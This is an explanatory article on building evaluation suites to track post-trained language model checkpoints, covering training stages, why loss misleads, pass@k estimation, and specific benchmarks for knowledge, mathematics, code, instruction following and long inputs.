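# Designing evaluation suites for tracking the progress of post-trained language models

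## What is an evaluation suite for a post-trained model, and what is it for?

A large language model starts out as a *base model*, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. A base model can continue a document, but it hasn't been trained to act as an assistant. *Post-training* is the further training that turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. During post-training, a team saves the model repeatedly, and each saved version is a *checkpoint*. The team's *evaluation suite* is the set of tests it runs on those checkpoints to find out which is better, and at what.

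*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face, a company that builds and hosts open models, made SmolLM3, a small model with three billion parameters. It includes lessons from evaluating thousands of models. The company's engineers admit that they made a mistake by starting training before many of their tests were ready.

### How post-training proceeds

Most teams begin with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). They collect prompts with good answers, often from a stronger model, and train the base model to reproduce the answers. The examples limit what the model can learn by imitation. If they include no good repairs of faulty code, the model can't learn from them what a good repair looks like.

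*Preference optimisation* trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The SmolLM3 team made more than 250,000 such pairs cheaply by taking the better answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and the worse one from a model about a fiftieth of that size. The best-known algorithm for this stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

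In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own answers instead of learning from ready-made ones. A grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When a program does the grading, by checking a number against the known solution or running code against tests, researchers call the method RL with verifiable rewards.

Not every model goes through all three stages. Hugging Face released SmolLM3 without any RL, mostly for lack of time, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with RL and no SFT. The Allen Institute for AI used the full sequence for its Olmo 3 reasoning models, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give the scores after each stage. Four rows for the 32-billion-parameter model:

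| Benchmark | Subject | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench | Precise instruction following | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA | Recall of facts | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Chat, with a model as judge | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The last column shows Olmo 3.1, for which the team extended RL from 750 steps to 2,300. Mathematics improved at every stage, so a team that tracked only mathematics would have judged every stage a success. But instruction following dipped under DPO before almost doubling, and the chat score gained nine points and later lost them all. Tracking only the chat score would have led a team to stop after DPO.

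### The decisions a suite serves

Developers use benchmark numbers to choose data mixes, training settings and which checkpoint to ship, according to Nathan Lambert's 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*. The usual procedure is an *ablation*, in which they train the model with one thing changed, run the suite, and compare the result with an unchanged baseline. Open Evals, the Hugging Face team behind an evaluation guidebook, warns that the choice of tests determines what developers end up optimising for.

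Evaluation scores can guide the choice of data mixture. Before fine-tuning SmolLM3, for example, the team considered an extra round of training on worked reasoning. They tried a dataset from NVIDIA, another called OpenThoughts, and the two together, and the combination scored best overall. When the model reasoned at length, fine-tuning from a checkpoint with this extra training, instead of from the plain base model, nearly tripled its scores on AIME 2025 and on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. That difference is large enough to act on without fine statistics.

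The effects of training settings are harder to see, because an average can hide them. Training on the SmolLM3 fine-tuning data for five passes (five *epochs*) instead of one raised the average score by only a few points but nearly doubled the LiveCodeBench score in the long-reasoning mode. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model. When it was too high, the average fell a little, but the AIME 2025 score fell steeply.

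An evaluation suite is also used to pick a checkpoint from a training run. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, examined 75 fine-tuning runs, mostly on mathematics, and found a median gap of 3.5 percentage points between the best and worst checkpoint of a run. In 60 of the mathematical runs, they chose checkpoints by accuracy on roughly 300 validation questions, then measured the chosen checkpoints on fresh questions. The average gain over keeping the last checkpoint was 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.33 to +0.35. Much of the spread between checkpoints was apparently luck on particular questions. These were small fine-tuning runs, so the result may not carry over to a long RL run, but it is a good reason to expect less from choosing among neighbouring checkpoints than from choosing between datasets.

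The suite also has to detect when further training damages a skill the model already had. *PRISM* (2026) reports such a loss in an 8-billion-parameter model trained further on documents of at most 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model's score on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long inputs, fell from 59.09 to 6.46 at a length of 128,000 tokens. Blending in some of the base model's weights and retraining on long documents raised the score to 42.16. A team with no long-input test in its suite would have released the damaged model without knowing about the loss.

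### Why the loss cannot settle these questions

Training already produces a number at every step, the *loss*, and reading it costs nothing. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_N$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Teams compute the loss on the training data and also on text they have kept out of training, where it goes by the name of *validation loss*. A low value means that the model predicts that particular text well.

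Training loss depends partly on how predictable the text is. Hugging Face notes that training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages because Wikipedia's next word is easier to guess, but this doesn't make the model more capable. Comparing two data mixtures by training loss therefore partly compares how predictable the mixtures are. A shared validation set removes this problem, but its text may not resemble the tasks. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a method of weighting datasets that achieved the lowest average perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on two large models but didn't consistently give the best scores on actual tasks. Similarly, in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), base models with worse loss often did as well as or better than the others after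 fine-tuning.

The best evidence for using validation loss to judge quality comes from O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026). *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* fine-tuned two families of models on four customers' tasks and had a model judge grade the output. With the model, dataset and fine-tuning method held fixed, lower validation loss went with higher judged quality (rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88), so the loss is a fair guide for choosing the learning rate within one recipe. It was not a good guide for comparing model families, because on some tasks Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of the same size but got worse grades.

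Validation loss was also a poor guide to the number of epochs. It reached its minimum by about two epochs and then climbed, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks, while the judged quality of the output held steady or rose. Over the same training, one model's score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, dropped from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. The rising loss wrongly suggested that performance on the trained task was getting worse, and it gave no sign that instruction following was the skill at risk. The judge's grades deserve slightly less weight because the researchers had refined the training data until it passed the same judge, so the judge was not independent.

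In RL, the number to watch is the reward, but it can miss some problems. When Hugging Face applied RL to SmolLM3's concise mode, in which the model is supposed to answer without long deliberation, both reward and benchmark scores went up. But the answers also grew longer, until the concise mode looked much like the deliberating one. Accuracy tests alone would have missed this too, so there is reason to measure the length of answers as well as their correctness.

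### Benchmarks and their scores

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. HumanEval, for example, consists of 164 hand-written Python problems, each with tests that the model's program must pass. The simplest score is *accuracy*, the share of tasks the model gets right.

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. The *avg@k* score reduces this noise by averaging accuracy over $k$ sampled answers to every question. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) uses 16 samples per question for the AIME contests and one for MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems. AIME needs more samples because each set has only 30 questions, so a lucky guess adds more than three points to the score with one sample per question, but about 0.2 points with 16.

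A similar-looking score, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Increasing $k$ makes avg@k a steadier estimate of the same quantity, but it changes what pass@k measures. Suppose a benchmark has two questions. Model A solves each of them half the time, and model B always solves one and never the other. Both have an expected avg@k of 50% for every $k$, but pass@2 is 75% for model A and 50% for model B.

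One could estimate pass@k by drawing exactly $k$ answers and looking for a success, but that is close to a coin flip on many questions. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the OpenAI paper that introduced HumanEval, drew a larger number $n$ of answers, counted the $c$ correct ones, and averaged this expression over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

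The denominator counts the ways to pick $k$ answers out of the $n$, and the numerator counts the picks that contain only failures. Their ratio is the chance of picking only failures, so one minus the ratio is the chance of at least one success. With $n=10$ samples, $c=3$ correct and $k=2$, there are $\binom{10}{2}=45$ possible pairs, and $\binom{7}{2}=21$ of them contain no correct answer. So pass@2 is $1-21/45$, or about 0.53.

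Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@k by putting the observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives results that are too low on average. For an observed rate of 0.3 and $k=2$, this method gives $1-(1-0.3)^2=0.51$. The bias arises because $(1-p)^k$ is convex for $k>1$, so errors in the estimated success rate $p$ raise its average. For $k=1$, the unbiased formula reduces to $c/n$, the ordinary success rate, so pass@1 and avg@k estimate the same thing.

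A team should choose between the two scores based on what it wants to know. Pass@1 approximates the success rate for a user who asks once. OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred, but the higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the hundred programs works. Very large values of $k$ also inflate a model's score by giving bad reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck, as *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns.

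For a team about to start RL, though, pass@k at large $k$ may be more informative than accuracy, because the most accurate checkpoint can be the wrong one to train further. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with SFT followed by RL and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one series, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Fine-tuning on the shortest worked examples raised the SFT score fastest but led to a worse model after RL than fine-tuning on a random selection did. Pass@k at large $k$ and the loss on held-out reasoning examples both predicted the outcome of RL much better. This makes sense for pass@k because the RL algorithm they used makes progress on a problem only if at least one of the sampled answers is correct.

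### Five kinds of evaluation

The Smol Training Playbook sorts the tests for a post-trained model into five kinds.

- *Capability evaluations* should detect a change in one underlying skill, such as mathematics, programming or scientific knowledge.
- *Integrated task evaluations* should detect whether the model can do something its users will ask of it, where several skills have to work together.
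- *Overfitting-prevention evaluations* should detect a gain that holds on one benchmark and disappears on similar but new problems.
- *Internal evaluations*, which a developer builds for its own model, should detect failures in behaviour that matters to that developer and that no public benchmark covers.
- *Informal evaluations*, in which people use the model or vote on its answers, should detect oddities that nobody thought to write a test for.

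These kinds describe purposes, so one benchmark can serve two of them. For example, GSMPlus consists of altered versions of the school mathematics problems in an older benchmark, GSM8K. A model's GSMPlus score measures its mathematical skill, and comparing it with the model's GSM8K score shows whether the model has learned the mathematics or only the familiar problems.

### From chat to whole pieces of work

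Evaluation suites have changed along with what teams train models to do. Lambert divides this history into four eras. In the chat era of 2022 and 2023, developers wanted models to have basic knowledge and a pleasant conversational style. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice tests. Open-ended answers had no answer key, so researchers used model judges, as in AlpacaEval, and public voting, as in Chatbot Arena.

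Over 2023 and 2024, post-training expanded to many skills at once, and evaluation suites grew to cover them. While developing the model Tülu 3 in the summer of 2024, Lambert's team tested knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, instruction following and safety. Models that reason at length before answering then quickly saturated those tests. From 2024 on, much harder tests replaced them: recent AIME contests, graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, and real software repairs in SWE-bench. Doctoral students and professors began writing the questions.

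In the current era, which Lambert calls "agents & real work", each task is a whole piece of professional work. The professionals who wrote the tasks in GDPval, one such benchmark, average 14 years in their industries. The model works inside a *harness*, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory, and a single attempt can last hours. Evaluation has become more expensive as a result. It took 10 to 20% of the computing budget while Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on the smaller Olmo 3 model, and Lambert cites an estimate that one thorough run of a modern agent suite can cost more than $100,000. A team can't run such a suite on every checkpoint, so it needs cheap tests for daily decisions and expensive ones for a few candidates.

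Each era has ended in *saturation*, when scores are so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates one model from another. A high score can also come from *contamination*, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers.

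## What do capability evaluations measure?

Developers run a capability evaluation to learn about one skill, such as mathematics, but they observe only answers to particular questions, so they need an argument that connects the answers to the skill. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) splits a benchmark into the phenomenon it should measure, the task that stands in for that phenomenon, and the metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. *Construct validity*, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a score supports claims about the phenomenon.

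A model's GSM8K score can rise because the model reasons better, makes fewer arithmetic mistakes, or has learned to put its answer in the place from which the grading program extracts it.

### How a program scores an answer

One method, *log-likelihood scoring*, compares the probabilities that the model gives to ready-made answers. The evaluator attaches each answer option to the question in turn, runs the model over the text, and reads off the probability of every token in the option. For a question $q$ and an option $a$ made of tokens $a_1,\dots,a_m$, the score is

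$$s(a)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(a_j\mid q,a_1,\dots,a_{j-1}),$$

and the option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Dividing by the length $m$ stops short options from winning just because they are short. Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.2, and another has three tokens with probability 0.5 each. The longer option's total probability is only 0.125, so without the division it would lose.

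When the prompt lists the options with letters, the evaluator only compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". In the *cloze* format, the prompt leaves the options out and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the full answers. Open Evals recommends cloze for small experiments early in pretraining, because models take a long time to learn the lettered format.

Log-likelihood scoring involves no random sampling, and it works on base models that can't yet answer in a consistent format. But it only compares the listed options, so a model can get credit for ranking the right one highest when it would have written a different answer. It also doesn't let a reasoning model reason before answering, and most commercial services don't provide the probabilities it requires.

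The alternative is *generative scoring*, which Lambert describes as standard for post-training since about 2024. The model writes an answer, and a program extracts the final result and compares it with the key. For Tülu 3, the prompt included instructions to reason briefly and then finish with a set phrase containing the letter of the chosen answer. Generative scoring is closer to real use, but the score also depends on how well the program extracts the answer.

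Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems and puts each final answer in a typeset box, as in `\boxed{42}`. If the grading program searches only for the words "The answer is", the model scores zero. Lambert cites a survey of prompting techniques that found formatting mismatches can reduce a model's score from 60% to near zero. Training data can cause such a mismatch. The mathematics dataset NuminaMath uses the box and another, MetaMath, uses the phrase, and Lambert warns that training on both can be worse than training on either alone. A team comparing the two datasets could choose one merely because its format matches the grader. For reasoning models, the program must also remove the reasoning before it searches for the answer, or it may extract a number that the model considered and rejected.

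Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require a specific output format. They recommend testing the format on its own and allowing retries. A model judge can extract answers more flexibly, but its errors affect the score, so the judge needs checking too. Evaluators can also easily count the answers that the scoring program couldn't parse. If a checkpoint's mathematics score falls while that count rises, formatting is the first cause to suspect.

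### Knowledge

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the hardest of a larger set. According to *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, experts with doctorates get 65% of them right, while skilled non-experts with web access get 34%. That gap is decent evidence that looking things up isn't enough to answer the questions without real understanding of the field.

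Each question has four options, so guessing alone gives about 25%. If a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is $k+(1-k)/4$, so a score of 40% corresponds to knowing only 20% of the answers. Real models don't divide so neatly into knowing and guessing, because they can often rule out an option or two, but a low score on a multiple-choice test still overstates what the model knows. A rise in the score shows that the model is better at picking the right answer to hard science questions. It does this through some mixture of recall and reasoning, and we can't tell from the score how much each contributes.

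SimpleQA is closer to a pure test of recall. Its short factual questions each have a single correct answer and no answer options, so a guess seldom succeeds. A rising score means the model retrieves more facts from memory. Hugging Face calls it a good test of factuality but notes that small models do poorly on it because their knowledge is limited.

An older test, MMLU, covers dozens of subjects with multiple-choice questions. One sample question is about GDP per capita in the United States in 1850. Lambert describes it as internet trivia more than intelligence, though he says MMLU scores closely tracked the knowledge gained in pretraining. Open Evals lists faults that people later found in the questions, including wrong answer keys and references to missing documents.

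### Mathematics

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for high-school students, with new problems every year. The first problem of 2025 was to find the sum of all number bases $b$ greater than 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. In base $b$, these numerals represent $b+7$ and $9b+7$. Since $9b+7=9(b+7)-56$, $b+7$ must divide 56. The only solutions with $b>9$ are $b=21$ and $b=49$, so the answer is 70.

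Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so answers are easy to grade and hard to guess. The SmolLM3 team averaged the scores of 64 answers to each problem. Grading checks only the final number, so a higher score shows that the model reaches correct answers more often, but not that its arguments would convince a mathematician.

The choice of problems narrows the claim further. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME contestants work without calculators, so the problem-setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Success on such problems wouldn't predict success on similar problems with larger numbers, where language models struggle. In the problem about bases, for example, the hardest arithmetic is finding the divisors of 56.

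MATH-500 draws its competition problems from an older and larger collection, MATH, and covers algebra, geometry and number theory, among other areas. Its answers can be fractions or formulas, so the grader has to recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer. A rise in score means much the same as on AIME, but the problems are easier.

### Code

LiveCodeBench takes its problems from the competitive programming sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. A typical problem describes an input and the output that a program should compute from it. The model writes the program, and the evaluator runs it against tests. Any program that passes counts as correct, however the model arrived at it. The benchmark also records each problem's date, so developers can look separately at results on problems that appeared after a model's training ended.

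The SmolLM3 team used 100 programming problems during development and 268 for the final release, with 16 answers to each. A higher score shows that the model is better at writing short, self-contained programs to an exact specification. These problems leave out much of what programmers do, such as finding their way around an unfamiliar codebase or changing one part of it without breaking another. SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the real software repairs in SWE-bench, is closer to that work.

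### Languages other than English

Hugging Face says there are few ways to test a model in languages other than English. It relies on Global MMLU, which consists of MMLU questions in many languages, with labels on those that depend on a particular culture. The labels matter because MMLU leans heavily towards American topics, and a model that fails a translated question about American law may still understand the language well. The full set has 590,000 prompts, so the SmolLM3 team used a version with 6,400 while developing the model.

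MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math) tests mathematics using GSM8K problems translated from English. As with GSM8K, the grader compares the model's final number with the answer key.

Scores on both tests depend on language ability and subject knowledge, and the English score helps separate the two. If a checkpoint gains six points on the Swahili questions and six in English, it probably got better at the subject, but if its English score doesn't change, the improvement is more likely to be in Swahili. Neither test shows whether the model writes good Swahili, because it can answer with just a letter or a number.

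Limits on answer length can also distort comparisons between languages. A model's vocabulary of tokens comes mostly from English text, so some languages need many times more tokens for a sentence of the same length. With a single limit, the evaluator would cut off some answers and count them as failures of mathematics or knowledge. Open Evals therefore advises setting the limit separately for each language.

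### Matching the test to the model

A test separates checkpoints poorly if it is too hard or saturated. Near the ceiling, even a large improvement is hard to see. For example, a training change that halves a model's error rate would raise accuracy from 40% to 70%, which is an obvious gain, but would raise it only from 96% to 98% in a stronger model, which is easy to confuse with chance.

The SmolLM3 team looked for tests that score above chance, have little noise, improve steadily with training and rank models consistently. For a model as small as theirs, that led to these choices:

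- They preferred GPQA Diamond to MMLU as the main knowledge test, because for small models it is far from saturated, gives a clearer signal and runs much faster.
- They regarded MATH-500 as a sanity test for small models and tracked AIME 2025 for progress. Reasoning models have largely saturated MATH-500, so a small rise means little, but a sharp fall would suggest that something has broken.
- They didn't usually consider SWE-bench Verified, although they thought it the more sophisticated measure of coding, because it tends to be too hard for small models. If one checkpoint repairs a single bug and the next repairs two, the team has learned almost nothing.

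The same reasoning leads to a different list of evaluations for frontier models. Hugging Face found GPQA Diamond very useful for a small model, but GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, scores 96.3% on it in Artificial Analysis' tests, missing about seven of the 198 questions. Some of those seven may have wrong answer keys, as Lambert notes that most benchmarks saturate at 90 to 95% because of incorrect labels. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of tests for comparing models, because it judged that models had saturated it.

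### Frontier tests in late 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of the index in October. Three of its tests continue the tradition of hard questions with checkable answers, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* documents how the company runs them:

| Test | Questions | Attempts at each | Form of answer | Scoring | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1 | Open | A model checks the answer against the key | None |
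| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 5 | Python function, formula or number | The benchmark authors' grading server | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 | 1 | Open | Accuracy and hallucination rate, separately | None |

HLE-Diamond is a refined selection from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. According to Scale AI, a data company that helped create HLE, nearly 1,000 subject experts contributed to it, competing for a $500,000 prize pool. The answers to such difficult questions are also hard to check. One HLE question concerned the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Lambert objects that scientists expect oganesson to be a solid and to react with other elements, and that it exists only as a few atoms made in laboratories. *HLE-Verified* (2026) classifies the defects in HLE's questions,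 answers and worked solutions. Its categories include questions that omit a necessary condition and problems that later theoretical results have invalidated.

Half of HLE-Diamond's questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, so a team can see which half produced a gain. But it can't compare the total with older HLE scores. About 27% of the 1,000 questions include images, compared with 14% in the original, so a model that reads diagrams badly loses more on the new set. Scores can also differ because a model grades the answers, which Open Evals says makes HLE results from different sources hard to compare.

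CritPt tests research-level physics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the original version as 71 unpublished challenges with about 190 smaller sub-tasks, and reports that experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each challenge. Many answers are formulas or Python functions. A function has to return correct values for whatever inputs the grader chooses, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. On Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, which keeps the results for the original questions, the best model scores 35.7%, so better models can still score much higher.

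Version 2 has revised questions and lets models run code, so some of any difference between a model's scores on the two versions will come from the tool. A rise on version 2 means that the model can solve more physics problems when it can run code. This is probably closer to how physicists work, but it no longer tests unaided reasoning. The index uses only the 40 hardest questions, so each is worth 2.5 points, which makes the score coarse. Giving the model five attempts at each question partly offsets this.

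The third test, AA-Omniscience, scores a wrong answer as worse than no answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used an automated agent to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. For one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place in a given unit, and the correct answer is 24.8. A grading model counts "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted. The prompt tells models to answer only when they are confident.

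With $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ unattempted questions, the scores are

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a},$$

$$\text{Omniscience Index}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right, which also include those it declined or answered in part.

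A more accurate model can also have a higher hallucination rate. At the benchmark's launch, OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the best accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore answered about 49% of all questions wrong, which gives it an index of roughly −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model from Anthropic, answered 16% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%. It answered about 22% of all questions wrong, for an index of about −6. The smaller model gave less than half as many correct answers but scored higher on the index because it declined to answer so often.

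Scores have risen much since then, although version 1.1 dropped the saturated questions and is harder for most models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score (the new name for the index) of 67. Those figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, so the most accurate model still often answers when it should decline. LFM3-1.7B, which is about half the size of SmolLM3, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, presumably because it declines most of the time.

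Neither rate is safe to optimise alone. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, and its index of 0 would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the launch results. For a post-training team, the two rates together are still more useful than accuracy alone. If hallucination falls while accuracy holds steady, the model has learned to recognise what it doesn't know, but if both fall, it may just have become reluctant to answer. Jackson and colleagues selected questions that are hard for leading models, and they warn that their grouping of models by reliability may not hold on easier ones.

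### From a score to a skill

Hugging Face reports that gains on LiveCodeBench translate into better coding models, but only in Python. The team is experienced but gives no figures. Psychologists would test the claim for *convergent validity*, which means that a score moves together with other measures of the same skill, and *discriminant validity*, which means that it doesn't move together with measures of unrelated skills. A team could run the same checkpoints on problems in another programming language, on repairs to real software, and on unrelated material such as history questions. If only the Python contest scores improve, the gain is specific to that kind of problem. If everything improves, including the history scores, the likely cause is something general, such as tidier formatting.

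A high correlation between two mathematics benchmarks across many models is weak evidence that they measure mathematics, because bigger models do better at almost everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard of open models. When researchers apply the statistical methods that psychologists use to find abilities behind test scores, the main "ability" that emerges is largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns's method assumes that size influences the underlying abilities and that those abilities, plus measurement error, produce the scores. It predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than methods that predict scores from size or from other benchmarks. Checkpoints from a single run all have the same size, so size can't explain correlations between their scores, but they can still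 share another cause, such as longer answers or better compliance with the grader's format.

Benchmark makers often don't argue that their benchmarks are valid. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it misses many of the benchmarks companies have built. Two experts coding the same paper agreed only moderately, but their disagreements are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

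They judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but note that contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are less comfortable treating success on its math problems as evidence of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and nobody measured how much each skill contributes.

A high average can also hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested leading models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four similar prompts. The top five models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but on average they succeeded consistently on only 85.8% of families. Much of that drop is expected, since four independent attempts at 97% accuracy all succeed only about 89% of the time, but it still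 matters to anyone who needs a model to get the same chore right every day. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved visual perception, a weakness that was obvious in a breakdown by question type but not in the overall accuracy.

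## What do integrated task evaluations add?

GPT-6 Astra gets nearly all of the science questions in GPQA Diamond right, but it can still run a small experiment badly. Epoch AI gave it and five other models 11 realistic tasks from its staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). For one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then treated those failures as a key finding about the models (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

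A capability test would probably have missed this weakness. A test question usually makes the required skill obvious, and the test ends once the model answers. In the experiment, the model had to choose the settings itself and then recognise that a strange result was its own fault.

Small errors also add up over a long job. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time and never repairs an error, it completes the whole job correctly with probability $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. At 95% per step, that falls to 36%. A three-point drop that looks minor on a capability test can therefore nearly halve the number of jobs completed correctly. A model that checks its work can do better, but checking is a separate skill. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) traced many failures on freelance projects to agents that couldn't verify their work and fix their mistakes.

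Training can also improve some skills without improving the ones that make a model usable. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares methods of selecting a smaller, better set of training examples. Training on the selected examples raised scores on benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality, but models trained on all the data consistently followed precise instructions better.

For SmolLM3, Hugging Face prioritized a model that "works well" as an assistant over high scores on abstract tests of intelligence. Besides capability tests, its evaluation suite therefore included IFEval for instruction following (541 prompts), RULER for long inputs (6,500), BFCL for tool use (4,441) and the hard version of MixEval for chat (1,000).

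### Following instructions

An instruction such as "write with a funny tone" is hard to grade because people disagree about what is funny. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using only instructions that a short program can check. Its benchmark, IFEval, has 25 types of instruction, including word limits, forbidden words, all-lowercase answers and output in JSON format. Each prompt combines an ordinary request with one or more of these instructions.

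One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requests the name, location and year in fewer than 487 words. The grading program counts the words but would pass an answer that named the wrong person. A higher IFEval score therefore means that the model follows formal constraints more reliably, but its answers may be no better otherwise.

Even simple checks can go wrong. If a model is told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks make an exact text match fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program also checks versions of the answer without its formatting marks, its first line or its last line, and accepts the answer if any version passes. This avoids penalizing a model for opening with "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass an answer that meets the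 word limit only because the program removed a line.

Evaluators can also choose whether to count individual instructions followed or prompts in which the model followed every instruction. GPT-4's answers in late 2023 scored 76.9% on strict prompt-level accuracy and 85.4% on loose instruction-level accuracy, with the other two combinations in between. Some researchers average all four. A gap of several points between two published IFEval scores may therefore come entirely from the choice of metric.

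The 25 constraint types are public, so a team can easily generate training data for them. Researchers check whether such training has raised a model's score by testing the model on constraints it hasn't practised, as in IFBench.

### Using long inputs

The best-known long-context test is Needle in a Haystack, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. Kamradt took a long run of essays about other subjects and inserted a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. He then asked the model to name the best thing to do in San Francisco. Testers vary the length of the text and the position of the sentence.

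The test helps identify models that can't access parts of their input at all. But the planted sentence is unrelated to the surrounding text and shares several words with the question, so a model can find it by matching words and ignoring the rest. Hugging Face calls the test too superficial to show how well models understand long inputs.

RULER (Hsieh et al., 2024) has 13 tasks that take away these advantages. Some hide several needles among similar decoys. In another, statements such as "X1 = 12345" and "X2 = X1" are scattered through the text, and the model must follow the chain to list every variable that has the value 12345. Missing one link makes the answer wrong. Other tasks ask for the most frequent words, which cannot be found in any single passage. Hsieh et al. tested 17 models that did almost perfectly on the simple needle test and supposedly handled at least 32,000 tokens, but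 only about half performed satisfactorily on RULER at that length.

RULER's texts are artificial, so a team can generate them at any length and grade them easily. That makes it good for detecting the kind of loss of long-input ability that *PRISM* reports, provided the team runs it during training. Hugging Face got RULER running only a few days before it released SmolLM3.

HELMET, by Yen and colleagues, is closer to what users do with long documents. Its tasks include summarising them, answering questions with citations and ranking search results. Yen and colleagues found that scores on artificial tasks like the needle test didn't reliably predict scores on these applications, and that scores on different applications correlated only weakly with one another. A team that wants to claim its model summarises long reports well should therefore test it on that task.

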